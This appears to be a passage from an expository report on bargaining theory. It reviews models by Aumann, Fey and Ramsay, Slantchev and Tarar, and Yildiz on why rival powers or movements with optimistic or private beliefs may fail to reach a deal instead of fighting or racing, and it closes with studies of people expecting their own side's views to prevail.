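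To show that two governments lacked a common prior, historians would need to find that they still disagreed after exchanging their real estimates and believing each other. Finding that they drew opposite conclusions from the same battle is not enough. Enemies rarely exchange real estimates and believe each other, so the record of past wars is unlikely to settle the question.

Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”*, defend their approach as a useful way to study how rational actors with different beliefs might settle their disagreements through war. This is a fair defense of a model, but someone trying to arrange a deal also needs to know how the parties' beliefs would respond to evidence, whether or not anyone can explain where those beliefs came from.

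Fey and Ramsay (2007) show how to turn any game in which rational players have different priors into an equivalent game in which the players share a prior but process information imperfectly. They also show how to do the reverse. The players' best choices are the same in both versions, so an observer who sees only what Red and Blue do at the bargaining table cannot tell whether they have different priors or are reasoning badly. Fey and Ramsay call the choice between the two descriptions largely a matter of taste, but they prefer to describe the players as imperfect reasoners because this at least suggests where the disagreement comes from.

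### Does believing in a value system justify expecting it to win?

*Agreeing to disagree politically* applies Aumann's theorem to public debate about matters of fact and accepts that perfectly rational people can have different values. Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to preserve wild habitats in which animals suffer. Under the theorem's conditions, though, they could not disagree about who would prevail, or about whether a particular process of reflection would vindicate the ecologists. What a given group of people or AI systems would conclude is a matter of fact, even if there are no moral facts.

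A moral view can still affect both predictions. Suppose a movement is 90% confident that its view is true. It thinks people would endorse the view after careful reflection with 80% probability if it is true and 20% if it is false. By its estimates, the chance that people would endorse the view after such reflection is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. This inference is legitimate if there is a moral truth, if reflection tends to lead people to it, and if the movement has good reason for its 90% confidence. If people were just as likely to endorse the view whether it was true or false, the movement's confidence would not affect this figure.

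To predict that it will prevail, the movement must also estimate how likely careful reflection is to decide who controls the future. Suppose that chance is one in four, and that otherwise the outcome depends on power, with even odds. The movement's chance of prevailing is then about 56%, only six points more than if it had no view about the moral truth. If a rival movement reasons in the same way about an incompatible view, the two estimates add up to 112%. Two movements with linear values could then agree on a division only if they expected to lose at least 12% of the whole between them through the contest. With the logarithmic values and 10,000 units of the earlier example, each would need only about 174 units, instead of 100, to accept a division.

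The weakest part of this reasoning is usually the 90%. Two movements with incompatible views cannot both be right, and each knows that the other has reflected and reached the opposite conclusion. If each treats its own reflection as a single toss, like Aumann's two people with a coin, it has some reason to expect other people's reflection to come out the same way, but it should give its rival's reflection equal weight. To stay more confident than its rival, it needs a reason that does not assume its own view is true. For example, it may know an argument the rival has never considered, or have evidence that the rival holds its view because it is profitable. If Hanson is right, being raised to hold a view is not such a reason when an upbringing in another country would have produced the opposite one.

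People who think of their values as preferences and do not believe in moral truth can infer even less from those values about whose values will prevail. Wanting something very much is no evidence that others will come to want it, except to the limited extent that people are alike.

The inference becomes wishful when a party raises its estimate because defeat would be terrible, or because it pays less attention to bad news. Aumann mentions the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or conflicts with what they already think. A party could test itself by estimating the chances of an imaginary movement that has the same members, money and weapons but values the party dislikes. In the example above, the movement's moral confidence justifies a difference of a few percentage points. If the movement gives itself a 90% chance and the imaginary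 one 50%, most of that 40-point difference is unjustified.

Some value systems include a prediction of their own success. A religious movement may believe that God has promised it victory, and a political one may believe that history is on its side. For their members, the prediction is as reasonable as the doctrine it follows from. Hanson's argument has little force against such a movement if it also believes that its members received the truth by revelation while others did not. That belief creates the kind of dispute about origins that he says differing priors require, and two movements with rival revelations could continue the dispute indefinitely. Neither would learn much from the other's confidence, since each already expects its opponents to be confident and wrong.

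## Does private information about strength prevent a deal between rational parties?

As Fearon pointed out, private information alone should not stop two parties with the same prior from making a deal, because they could tell each other what they know and agree on the odds. He argued that they don't do this because each has an incentive to misrepresent its strength.

Suppose Blue knows whether it is strong, with a 70% chance of beating Red, or weak, with a 30% chance, but Red does not. Both value resources linearly, and the contest would harm each as much as losing a 10% share. A weak Blue would accept as little as 20% of the resources, while a strong Blue would insist on at least 60%. If Red believed Blue's claims, a weak Blue could triple its share by claiming to be strong. Red therefore has no reason to believe the claim, even when it is true.

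### Alice and Bob roll dice

In 2007, Fey and Ramsay argued that private information about strength cannot lead two rational countries into a war that both have chosen. They begin with a dice game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die, see only their own number, and announce at the same moment whether they want to play. If both do, the higher number wins 1, the lower number loses 1, and a tie is worth nothing. Each also pays a fee of less than 1/6. If either declines, nobody wins, loses or pays anything.

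Suppose Alice rolls a 4. If Bob's number could be anything, she would win half the time and lose a third of the time, for an average gain of 1/6, which is more than the fee. She would also want to play with a 5 or a 6, but not with a 3 or less. If she has a 6 and Bob has a 5, she gives herself an 83% chance of winning and he gives himself 67%, so their estimates add up to 150%.

But they play only if Bob agrees, and Bob does not want to play with a 3 or less either. If he agrees, he has at least a 4, so Alice can do no better than tie with a 4. She should therefore decline with a 4, and so should he. Once both of them decline with a 4, a 5 can do no better than tie, so they should decline with a 5 too. That leaves only sixes, which always tie, and neither wants to pay a fee for a certain tie, so Alice and Bob never play.

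A country whose generals say its troops are excellent is like a player who has rolled a 6. If its rival is also willing to fight, the country should suspect that the rival has received a similar report.

### Why neither side would stand firm

Fey and Ramsay's theorem replaces the dice with any private information about strength, the costs of war or the likely terms of a settlement. Two countries with a common prior each decide whether to stand firm, and they go to war only if both do. Either can choose a settlement instead, even if the other stands firm. War is public, so both know when it is happening. It costs both of them something, while a settlement wastes nothing. Under these conditions, no equilibrium includes a war. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own.)

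If such an equilibrium existed, each country would know when the true scenario was one in which war occurs, because war is public. In each of these scenarios, whatever its private information, each country would have to expect at least as much from war, after costs, as from a settlement, or it would settle. The same would then be true on average across these scenarios. In every scenario, the two countries' chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares in the settlement. Their combined average payoff from war would therefore have to be at least 1, but the costs of war make it less than 1. The proof of Aumann's theorem relies on the same kind of averaging.

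Fey and Ramsay illustrate the result with a hotline. If two countries both know they are about to fight, at least one will want to call the other with an offer the other will accept. They suggest that historians reexamine accounts that blame the First World War on optimism on both sides. The German general Moltke, for example, wanted to fight Russia early because he expected Germany's position to get worse.

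The theorem also holds for some leaders who reason badly, including many who ignore bad news. But Fey and Ramsay give an example of a mistake that makes war possible. Red would win in scenario 2, which has a probability of 3/8, and lose in scenarios 1 and 3, which have a probability of 1/4 each. (Both sides would recognize a fourth scenario and settle.) If scenario 2 is true, Red learns that it will win. If 1 or 3 is true, Red doesn't learn this, but fails to conclude that 2 is false. It does rule out the other losing scenario, so it weighs scenario 2 against only one losing scenario and gives itself a 60% chance of winning. Blue cannot tell the three scenarios apart and gives itself a 57% chance. If war costs each side 5% of the prize, both would rather fight than split it equally.

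*A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) describes a simpler mistake. Two players each own either 100 or nothing, with equal probability, and the winner of a war takes everything they both own, less the cost. Suppose war costs 5 and a richer player beats a poorer one 90% of the time, while equally rich players have even odds. A rich rival offers a bigger prize but is harder to beat. A player with 100 who takes this into account expects 91.5 from war and prefers to keep the 100. A player with 100 who knows the average prize and the average chance of winning, but overlooks the connection between them, expects 101.5 and prefers war.

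Fey and Ramsay also assume that the terms of a settlement do not depend on which side asks for it. Without this assumption, two countries can go to war even if neither has private information. Suppose that each has an even chance of winning a war. If both negotiate, they get half of the prize each, but if only one negotiates, the other stands firm and gets everything. If war costs each country less than half of the prize, each does better by standing firm whatever the other does, so both stand firm and they go to war.

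### Asking for too much

Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that Fey and Ramsay's game lets one country impose peace on another that would rather fight. In their example, each side has an even chance of winning, and war costs each a quarter of the prize, so both know that fighting is worth 25% of the prize to each of them. The only settlement available gives one side 80% and the other 20%. The second side would rather fight, but it has to accept the settlement if the first side chooses it. Neither side has private information, so peace in this example doesn't depend on what they infer from each other's actions.

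Slantchev and Tarar instead use a standard model of crisis bargaining, in which one side makes a single offer and the other either accepts it or fights. Suppose Red makes the offer to Blue, with the numbers from the start of this section. Red could offer 60%, which Blue accepts whether it is strong or weak, and keep 40%. Red could also offer 20%, which a weak Blue accepts, leaving Red with 80%. A strong Blue refuses and fights, and Red then has a 30% chance of winning, which is worth 20% after subtracting its losses from fighting. If Red thinks Blue is equally likely to be strong or weak, the low offer is worth 50% on average, compared with 40% for the safe one. Red therefore makes the low offer, and if Blue is strong, they fight even though both would have preferred a deal giving Red 40% and Blue 60%. Political scientists call this the risk-return trade-off.

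Let *s* be a strong Blue's chance of winning, *w* a weak Blue's, and *a* and *b* the two parties' costs. Red will make the safe offer only if it thinks the probability that Blue is strong is at least

(*s* − *w*) / (*s* − *w* + *a* + *b*)

which is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, in this example. Higher costs lower the threshold. If the contest cost each party 20% instead of 10%, Red would make the safe offer once it thought Blue was at least as likely to be strong as weak. If the costs were close to zero, Red would make the low offer unless it was almost certain that Blue was strong.

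In this model, war can occur even when both sides would accept some division. Suppose Blue is strong, and Red thinks there is a 60% chance of this. Red gives itself a 46% chance of winning, and Blue gives itself 70%. These estimates add up to 116%, which is within the 120% that the costs allow, so both would accept any division that gives Red between 36% and 40%. But Red expects 44% from the low offer, so it makes that offer and Blue refuses.

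Red would be much more cautious if its values had diminishing returns. In the earlier example with 10,000 units and logarithmic values, a strong Blue would accept about 631 units and a weak one about 16. Red would make the safe offer of 631 if it thought there was even a 1% chance that Blue was strong, because that offer takes only about 6% of its resources and a lost war takes nearly all of them. With square-root values and no costs, Red would make the safe offer if it thought the chance was at least about 37%, and with linear values and no costs, it would need to be certain that Blue was strong.

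### What happens after a refusal

According to Fey and Ramsay, war occurs in models like this one only because the rules give Red no chance to respond to Blue's refusal. Once Blue has refused the low offer, Red knows that Blue is strong. Red would now offer 60% and keep 40%, since fighting is worth only 20% to it. Fey and Ramsay conclude that Red is no longer optimistic when the war begins.

Slantchev and Tarar reply that Red may not learn enough from a refusal. Suppose that Blue's chance of winning is 25%, 50% or 75%, that Red considers all three equally likely, and that each side would lose 10% of the stakes by fighting, whoever wins. Red does best by offering 15%, which only the weakest Blue would accept. After a refusal, Red still doesn't know whether Blue's chance is 50% or 75%. If Red could make one more offer, it would choose 40%, and a Blue with a 75% chance would refuse again.

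Slantchev and Tarar also consider what would happen if Red could answer every refusal with a new offer and Blue could not attack while Red wanted to continue negotiating. If Red liked the existing distribution, it could preserve it by making unacceptable offers forever, leaving Blue with less than it could expect from war. They call this result "substantively silly". They think a realistic model needs a point at which a refusal leads to war, because Red has no reason to concede anything if Blue has no way to fight.

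They also reject the comparison with trade, because traders and countries have different reasons to hide what they know. A trader who knows an asset is valuable wants to look uninformed so that the other person will sell it. A country wants to look strong whether or not it expects to win a war, because the other side may then give it better terms. In the dice game, agreeing to play is good evidence of a high roll, because a player with a low roll has nothing to gain by agreeing. But in a crisis, a weak country may threaten war in the hope that its rival will back down first.

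A threat is informative only if it is too risky for a weak country to make. A strong country may therefore have to accept some danger of war to show its strength. It may take actions that commit it to fighting, and if both sides do this, they may end up in a war that neither wanted.

### If either side can start the war

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, respond that Slantchev and Tarar's model does not contain mutual optimism, because only one side has private information. Slantchev and Tarar call the side making the offer optimistic if it thinks its rival is likely enough to be weak that the low offer is worth the risk. In the example above, Red counts as optimistic when it is 60% confident that its rival is weak, even though it gives itself less than an even chance of winning.

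Fey and Ramsay compare the problem to an office shared by two students, either of whom can turn on the light. The light may be on when only one of them is there, so finding it on when both are there does not show that it takes two people to turn it on. Similarly, if either country can start a war, one optimistic country may be enough for war to break out.

Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, analyze this for two countries that must either split a prize equally or fight for it. Each country may have a new offensive weapon, a defense against it, or neither. It knows which of these it has but considers all three equally likely for its rival. War costs each country less than a fifteenth of the prize. The table shows a country's chance of winning against each kind of rival and what happens in the game's only equilibrium.

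| The country has | Rival has the weapon | Rival has the defense | Rival has neither | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon | 50%, war | 30%, war | 90%, war | 57% |
| The defense | 70%, war | 50%, peace | 50%, peace | 57% |
| Neither | 10%, war | 50%, peace | 50%, peace | 37% |

In this equilibrium, only countries with the weapon attack. A country's decision makes a difference only if its rival does not attack, so each country should assume that its rival does not have the weapon. Under that assumption, a country with the weapon has a 60% chance of winning, so it attacks. A country with the defense has only a 50% chance, so it accepts the split, even though both types of country should prefer war to half of the prize if they judge only by their average chance of winning.

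In this example, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. Two countries with the defense remain at peace, even though each is optimistic before considering how its rival will act. A country with the weapon attacks a country that has neither the weapon nor the defense, even though only the attacker is optimistic.

War is possible even if neither side is optimistic. In Fey and Ramsay's other example, one of the three types of country is vulnerable and loses to the other two 65% of the time, while all other matches are even. If war costs each side between 5% and 15% of the prize, no country would choose to fight over taking half the prize based on its average chance of winning alone. One equilibrium is peaceful, but in another every country attacks unless it is vulnerable. In that equilibrium, a country that is not vulnerable attacks because its choice matters only if its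 rival is vulnerable, since any other rival will attack anyway. Two countries chosen at random then go to war eight times out of nine.

Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that if either side can start a war, and either could receive information that would make it optimistic, then every equilibrium in which the countries do not randomize carries some risk of war. They also prove that in any such equilibrium with war, the countries fight in at least one scenario without mutual optimism. Both results assume that the countries cannot bargain over the terms of the settlement. In the table, a country with neither the weapon nor the defense would be willing to give an armed rival more than half, but it has no way to make that offer.

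### Could any procedure guarantee a deal?

In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) use mechanism design, a branch of economics, to study all bargaining procedures at once, whether the parties make one offer each, negotiate for years or ask a mediator to decide. By the revelation principle, a mediator could produce any outcome that rational parties would reach under some procedure by asking them for their private information and applying a rule that gives neither a reason to lie. So if no such rule guarantees peace, no bargaining procedure does. They also require that either party be free to reject a settlement and fight, taking into account anything it has learned from the negotiations.

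If the parties agree on the odds of winning and only their costs of fighting are secret, a mediator can guarantee a deal by giving each party a share equal to its chance of winning. A party with a 60% chance would rather have 60% of the prize than fight, however low its costs, and it gains nothing by lying about them because they do not affect its share. Fearon's model of bargaining with private information used secret costs, so the wars in it depend on how the parties bargain.

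The same division works if the parties are risk-averse and hide how much they dislike risk. A party with logarithmic values would no longer benefit from pretending that its values were linear.

Private information about strength is a harder problem. If a procedure always ends in a settlement, a weak party can claim to be strong without risking a fight. The procedure must therefore give a party the same share on average whether it claims to be weak or strong, because otherwise a weak party would make whichever claim got it the larger share. That share must also be large enough for the party to accept even if it is as strong as it could be.

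Let *P* be the chance of winning that one party would give itself if it had the best possible private information about its own strength, and let *Q* be the same for the other party. If the two costs are known and equal *a* and *b*, a procedure that guarantees peace exists only if

*P* + *Q* ≤ 1 + *a* + *b*

This condition has the same form as the earlier one for two linear parties with known estimates, but it applies to the strongest each party could be, even if both are actually weak. If it holds, a fixed split is enough to guarantee peace. Otherwise, the parties may still make a deal in many cases, but no procedure can rule out war in every case.

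In the example of Red and Blue, if Red thinks Blue is equally likely to be strong or weak, it gives itself a 50% chance of winning. A strong Blue gives itself 70%, so *P* + *Q* is 120%, the highest total at which peace can be guaranteed, given the costs of war. A mediator could guarantee peace by giving Red 40% and Blue 60%, but Red would rather make the low offer, which is worth 50% to it. If Red puts the probability that Blue is strong between one half and two thirds, war is possible only because Red can make a single final offer. If Red puts it below one half, no procedure can guarantee peace.

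In the example with the weapon and the defense, the most confident countries each put their chance of winning at 57%, which adds up to about 113%. The two countries' costs of war total less than the extra 13%, so even a mediator who could choose any terms could not guarantee peace.

An outsider could ensure a deal by adding to the prize. Suppose each party might be strong enough to give itself a 70% chance of winning, and the contest would use up resources worth 20% of the prize in total. Adding another 20% to the prize would then be enough. Fey and Ramsay suggest that a superpower or an international organization might provide this, but it is hard to see who could if the prize is most of the reachable universe.

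The 2007 paper also examines a case in which each country knows only what war is worth to itself and that war would waste part of the prize. If all combinations of war values consistent with this are equally likely, no procedure can guarantee peace. In a revised version that focuses on secret costs and secret strength, Fey and Ramsay (2010) conclude that uncertainty about a rival's costs may be fairly harmless, while uncertainty about its strength makes peace much harder to guarantee.

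### Who could start a contest for the future?

A country can start a race for a decisive advantage just by continuing its own program. The United States would not need China's consent, and neither could force the other to accept a settlement that the other thought was worse than racing. The assumption behind Fey and Ramsay's 2007 theorem, that either side can always choose a settlement, therefore does not fit rival great powers. It is more realistic for companies or movements within one country if a government that is not itself a competitor can impose terms on them.

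A model with a single final offer does not fit perfectly either, because rivals can keep negotiating while they race, and Red could raise its offer after a refusal. But Red would learn little from a refusal if even a weak Blue would lose almost nothing by refusing and continuing to race. The deadline for a deal would come when one side's lead became irreversible, and the parties might not recognize that moment until it had passed. Red therefore could not safely assume that it would have time to make a better offer.

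The most important secrets in such a race would probably be about strength, such as how close a rival is to a breakthrough. If the parties have linear values and the contest's costs are small compared with the prize, even modest secrets of this kind can make it impossible to guarantee a deal. Parties with logarithmic values have far more room to agree, since both would accept an equal split of the 10,000 units even if private information made each 92% confident of winning. They would not need to reveal anything, because the split would be the same whatever they knew.

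It would be easier to agree on such a rule before anyone had secrets to protect. Fey and Ramsay leave open whether countries would adopt a peaceful procedure before they knew the circumstances in which they would use it. Suppose Red and Blue expect that one of them will learn whether it is strong or weak, which are equally likely, and that the other will make a single final offer, but they don't know who will have which role. The party that makes the offer can expect 50% on average and the other 40%, so before the roles are known each expects 45%. If they agree in advance to give 60% to the party with the secret and 40% to the other, each expects 50%. A party that already knew it would make the offer would have to be compensated to accept this agreement, because its share would fall from an expected 50% to 40%.

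## Why might the parties wait instead of settling now?

Secrets are one reason to agree early, and Forethought gives another that applies even without them. If both parties agree on the odds, they should expect the gains from a deal to shrink over time.

### The case for dealing early

The first of the argument's two parts is that parties who agree on the odds cannot expect their shared estimate to rise or fall. If the United States and China both put the chance of an American victory at 80% today and both expected to put it at 85% next year, they would already have reason to say 85%. Their possible future estimates, weighted by likelihood, must therefore average to today's estimate. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

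Second, the surplus is a concave function of the odds (its graph bends downward), so a move toward certainty shrinks the surplus more than an equal move toward even odds raises it. With 10,000 units and logarithmic values, the surplus at odds of 80% is about 8,409 units. If news is about to move the odds to either 70% or 90%, with equal probability, the surplus would rise by about 944 units in the first case and fall by about 2,392 in the second, so on average it would fall by 724.

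The stronger power might still want to wait. If the two powers always split the surplus equally, it would get about 5,789 units today. After the news it would get either 5,308 or 6,989, and it values that gamble as much as a guaranteed 6,091. The weaker power would get 4,211 units today, but it values waiting only as much as a guaranteed 3,759. The two guaranteed amounts add up to about 9,849, which leaves 151 of the 10,000 units available today. The weaker power can therefore offer its rival slightly more than 6,091 units today, and both will prefer that to waiting. Forethought concludes that a side payment of this kind makes an early deal attractive to both sides, however uneven the odds.

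The powers gain these 151 units by insuring each other against the news, which they can do only before it arrives. That is far less than the 724 units by which the surplus shrinks, because a later deal would still divide all 10,000 units. Parties with linear values would lose nothing from the news itself. Their surplus equals the resources the contest would use up, whatever the odds, so they have a reason to settle now only if waiting harms them in some other way.

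Forethought also sees a reason to wait, because the parties may not yet understand what they are giving away. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people quickly sold theirs for very little. To reduce this risk, the parties could begin by dividing only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years and negotiate again near the end of that period, much as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years. However, the stronger party would have the advantage in the second negotiation, so both might spend the 20 years racing to become the stronger one.

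### Expecting good news

When the parties disagree about the odds, each expects its own estimate to stay the same on average but expects its rival's to move toward its own. Suppose Red gives itself an 80% chance of prevailing and Blue gives Red only 20%. A public test is coming that has an 80% chance of favoring whichever side would really prevail. Red thinks the test has a 68% chance of favoring Red. A result for Red would raise Blue's estimate of Red's chances to 50%, and a result for Blue would lower it to about 6%. On average, Red therefore expects Blue's estimate to rise from 20% to about 36%. By the same reasoning, Blue expects Red's estimate to fall from 80% to about 64%.

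In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), Yildiz explains why negotiators put up with wasteful delays. A party that thinks it is strong must also think events will probably show this, and that its rival will then accept worse terms. If both parties think this way, both prefer to wait.

Suppose there are only two dates, and Red and Blue have linear values and can sign only fixed splits. They can sign one today or wait for a public event that will show which of them is stronger. Waiting uses up a tenth of the resources, and the stronger side then gets 80% of what remains. The stronger side therefore ends up with 72% of the original resources and the weaker side with 18%.

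Suppose waiting would leave the stronger party with 72% of the original resources and the weaker party with 18%. If each party thinks it has an 80% chance of being the stronger one, each expects to get 0.8 × 72% + 0.2 × 18% = 61.2% by waiting, and won't sign today for less. Together they demand at least 122.4%, so they don't reach a deal and lose a tenth of the resources by waiting.

If both agree that Red has the 80% chance, Red still needs 61.2%, but Blue needs only 28.8%. Their demands add up to 90%, so they can agree to any split that gives Red between 61.2% and 71.2%.

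More generally, let *p* and *q* be each party's estimate of its own chance of being shown to be stronger, *c* the fraction of the resources that waiting uses up, and *k* the stronger side's share of the rest. A fixed split that both prefer to waiting exists only if

(1 − *c*)[1 + (2*k* − 1)(*p* + *q* − 1)] ≤ 1

With *c* at 10% and *k* at 80%, the parties will settle today only if their estimates add up to at most about 118.5%. If each party gives itself an 80% chance of prevailing, they will settle today only if waiting would use up at least 26.5% of the resources.

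Two logarithmic parties would wait too. Since even the weaker side would be left with 18%, each would want about 55% to sign today.

### How long would they wait?

Yildiz studies a longer negotiation in which two players divide a dollar that loses a little value every round. In each round, a randomly chosen player makes an offer, and the other accepts or refuses. Making offers is an advantage, so a player's chance of making them represents bargaining power. Each player expects to make more of the offers than his rival expects him to. Both know they disagree, and both revise their estimates as they see who makes the offers.

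In equilibrium, the players settle in a particular round, which both can work out at the start. They do not know the terms in advance, because these depend on who makes the offers until then. Each player expects to make most of those offers, so they wait, even though both can see that some other arrangement would leave them both better off.

*Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2010) reviews this research, corrects a mistake in the original proof, and gives upper and lower limits for the settlement date. Suppose each player expects to make 80% of the offers, holds this view as firmly as if he had learned it from 10 earlier rounds, and loses 0.1% of the dollar's value with each round of delay. They will settle between about round 44 and round 67, when their expected shares of the offers will still add up to between 108% and 111%. Their optimism would take almost 6,000 rounds to become negligible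 by Yildiz's definition.

The players settle this early because their estimates soon stop changing much. At first, a few rounds can change a player's mind, so his rival has a good reason to wait. Later, each new round changes the estimates so little that the players would lose more by waiting than they could gain. If they held the same 80% estimates as firmly as if 1,000 earlier rounds had produced them, they would agree immediately. It can therefore be easier to settle with an opponent who is unlikely to change his mind, because there is less to gain by waiting to persuade him.

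According to the review, players who learn in this way can lose about 17% of what they are dividing. The review also describes a study in which the economist Watanabe fitted a similar model to malpractice cases in Florida from 1985 to 1999. He estimated that plaintiffs initially gave themselves about a 96% chance of winning in court and defendants gave themselves about 70%, while plaintiffs' actual chance was about 50%. The model predicted an average delay of 6.6 quarters between filing and settlement, compared with 7.4 in the data. Watanabe inferred these beliefs from how the cases went rather than asking the litigants, so the fit shows that optimism and learning could explain the delays but does not rule out other causes, such as private information.

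### Why lasting optimism may not cause delay

Yildiz's *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (2003) appears to show the opposite of *Waiting to Persuade*, published a year later. It proves that two players agree immediately if they know that both will stay optimistic for long enough, even if they are extremely optimistic.

Optimism can delay agreement. Suppose two players are dividing a dollar that is worth 100 cents today, 70 cents tomorrow and nothing after that. Each is certain that he will make tomorrow's offer. Since his rival would then have to accept anything, each expects to get all 70 cents. Neither will take less than that today, and there are only 100 cents to divide, so they cannot agree.

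Suppose that the bargaining can last four days, the dollar loses 30% of its value each day, and each player is always certain that he will make every remaining offer. They would not settle on the third day, because each would expect to take the whole dollar on the fourth, when it would be worth about 34 cents. On the second day, a player would therefore reject any offer below about 34 cents. The dollar would be worth 70 cents that day, so the player making the offer could keep about 36. Each player is certain on the first day that he will make that offer, so each expects about 36 cents from waiting. Their demands add up to about 72 cents, which is less than the full dollar, so they settle on the first day.

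Extending the negotiation makes each player's confidence less valuable, because his rival will still be confident tomorrow and will concede little. The theorem assumes that seeing who made past offers teaches the players nothing about who will make future ones. In *Waiting to Persuade*, they do learn from this, and each hopes to change the other's mind. They delay agreement when they expect optimism to fall by a large amount compared with what they lose by waiting. In the two-date example, the event removes their entire disagreement at once.

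The theorem concerns optimism about the terms of a later agreement, which the rival would have to accept. In that case, it can help that movements with rival prophecies don't expect to convert each other. Their disagreement remains an obstacle when each expects to win a contest, because winning doesn't require the rival's consent. Yildiz points out that players may also be optimistic about an outside option, which a player can take by leaving the negotiation. If each is certain that his own option will be worth more than half of today's prize, even after allowing for delay, they cannot agree today, however long the negotiation could last.

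### Pretending to be optimistic

In these models, each player knows what the other believes, and a more optimistic player gets more. Yildiz expects that if beliefs were private, players would try to build a reputation for optimism. They would also gain by seeming firm in their beliefs, since a rival with no hope of persuading them has less reason to wait.

Park (2022), in *Essays on the Theory of Bargaining and Economics of Matching Platforms*, gives the example of two co-authors who separately negotiate advances with a publisher less optimistic about their book than either of them. The more optimistic co-author loses something by holding out longer but gets better terms. Park proves that the less optimistic one always prefers the other's outcome to his own, even when he judges both by his own estimate of the book's prospects. If the publisher cannot tell how optimistic a writer is, a less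 optimistic writer will imitate a more optimistic one, provided the publisher thinks real optimism is likely enough. He will stop pretending before a real optimist would have settled.

Blue can gain by pretending to be optimistic even if it can't convince Red that it is strong. Red only has to believe that Blue thinks it is strong and will hold out. Suppose that in the two-date example both parties privately think they are equally likely to be shown to be stronger. Each values waiting at 45%, so both would accept an equal split. If Blue convinces Red that it gives itself a 68% chance, Red will expect it to refuse anything below about 55%, and Red would rather concede that much than wait. But if both parties pretend and neither gives in, they will lose a tenth of the resources by waiting, even though they agree on the odds.

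### When the news also decides the contest

In a lawsuit, the parties can often wait for decisive evidence without risking everything they have. *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018) models a case in which one piece of public evidence may reveal how the judge will rule. The defendant pays a settlement if the evidence favors the plaintiff, but pays nothing if it favors the defendant, because the plaintiff can then no longer credibly threaten to go to trial. The two sides wait as long as their disagreement about the expected settlement exceeds their combined costs of waiting. If they are optimistic enough, they go to trial unless the evidence arrives first.

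A party that waits for similar evidence about who will control the future could lose everything. Suppose the event in the two-date example gives the stronger side all of the remaining 90%. Two linear parties that each give themselves an 80% chance of being the stronger side would then each value waiting at 72% and be even less willing to settle. Two logarithmic parties would be more willing to settle. If the loser kept only 1 of the original 10,000 units, each would accept about 15% to avoid the risk, so they could easily sign today.

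Parties with logarithmic utility are most at risk if they wait in the mistaken belief that the winner will share. An early weapons test might leave time to bargain, but a firmly optimistic party could dismiss the result as a fluke. It might be convinced only once its rival had a decisive advantage and no longer needed a deal.

Uncertainty about when the decisive breakthrough will come removes one reason to wait. Negotiators often hold out until just before a known deadline, and optimism can explain why. Yildiz (2004), in *Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines*, shows that this effect disappears if the deadline is random and the parties can make offers arbitrarily often. But the parties may still wait for news they expect to persuade their rival, though they don't know whether it will come before the breakthrough or be the breakthrough itself.

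An early deal might not last. Forethought notes that a party has a strong reason to break an agreement once it becomes confident that it could take most of the resources by doing so. If news later convinced both sides which was stronger, the stronger side could have a reason to abandon the deal.

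## Do people expect their own side to prevail, and does that block agreements?

The models of bargaining failure start with parties that are already optimistic. To learn whether real people expect their own side to win, psychologists have asked people with opposing views to forecast how popular those views will become. To learn whether this expectation stops people from agreeing, economists and legal scholars have put them on opposite sides of a dispute and watched whether they settle.

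### Expecting others to come round

In *The Belief in a Favorable Future* (2017), Rogers, Moore and Norton tested whether people think others will come to share their opinions. They first surveyed 254 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants gave their views on nine subjects, including abortion, climate change, President Trump, and Coke versus Pepsi, and predicted how opinion would change, in most cases over 20 years. On every subject, a majority (from 64% to 91%) expected opinion to move toward their own view.

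Those percentages do not prove bias, because many of these people may have been right. If support for same-sex marriage is already rising, a supporter who expects it to keep rising is only following the trend. Comparing people who disagree is more informative. Of those who wanted abortion to be easier to get, 91% predicted that in 20 years more Americans would prefer it to be easier than harder. Of those who wanted it to be harder to get, 47% made the same prediction and 53% predicted the opposite. Both groups leaned toward their own side, but the second did so only slightly. Nearly half of the second group expected to be outnumbered, which gives them good reason to want a deal.

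In another of the studies, 602 people said whether they supported Trump and guessed what share of the site's users supported him now and would support him in a year. His supporters guessed 49% now and 57% in a year, while his opponents guessed 37% and 29%. His opponents therefore expected 71% of users to be on their side in a year. The shares that the two groups expected for their own sides add up to 128%, compared with 112% for the present. About 35% of the participants (213 of 602) supported Trump, so his opponents' guess about the present was nearly right and his supporters' guess was too high.

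The share of voters someone expects to agree with him is different from his chance of winning. If he expects 57% to agree, he may be almost certain of a majority. If a vote gave everything to the larger group, the two sides' estimates of their own chances could add up to much more than 128%.

### Betting on what one wants

It may be partly reasonable for people to expect others to agree with them. Rogers and colleagues note that researchers debate this, and that some argue a person's own opinion is legitimate evidence about what others think. In this respect, an opinion is like one toss of Aumann's coin, which is some evidence of how the next toss will land. People who live among like-minded neighbors also see different evidence from people who do not, so two groups could disagree about the future without either reasoning badly.

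That explanation does not work for another part of the Trump study, in which the researchers randomly gave people a financial interest in the outcome. Half would receive a bonus that grew by one cent for every percentage point that support for Trump rose over the next year. For the other half, the bonus grew by one cent for every point that support fell. Everyone estimated what their bonus would be worth and could earn an extra dollar by coming within five cents of the true value.

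People who would profit from a rise in Trump's support predicted a rise of about 8 points on average, and people who would profit from a fall predicted a fall of about 10. Even Trump's opponents predicted a rise when they would profit from one, though a smaller rise than his supporters predicted. Private information cannot explain the difference between the two groups, because people were assigned to them at random. The dollar offered for an accurate prediction was also worth far more than the few cents at stake in the bet, so a careful forecaster would have ignored the bet's direction. The wording may have contributed, since people asked to estimate a bonus may assume it will be worth something.

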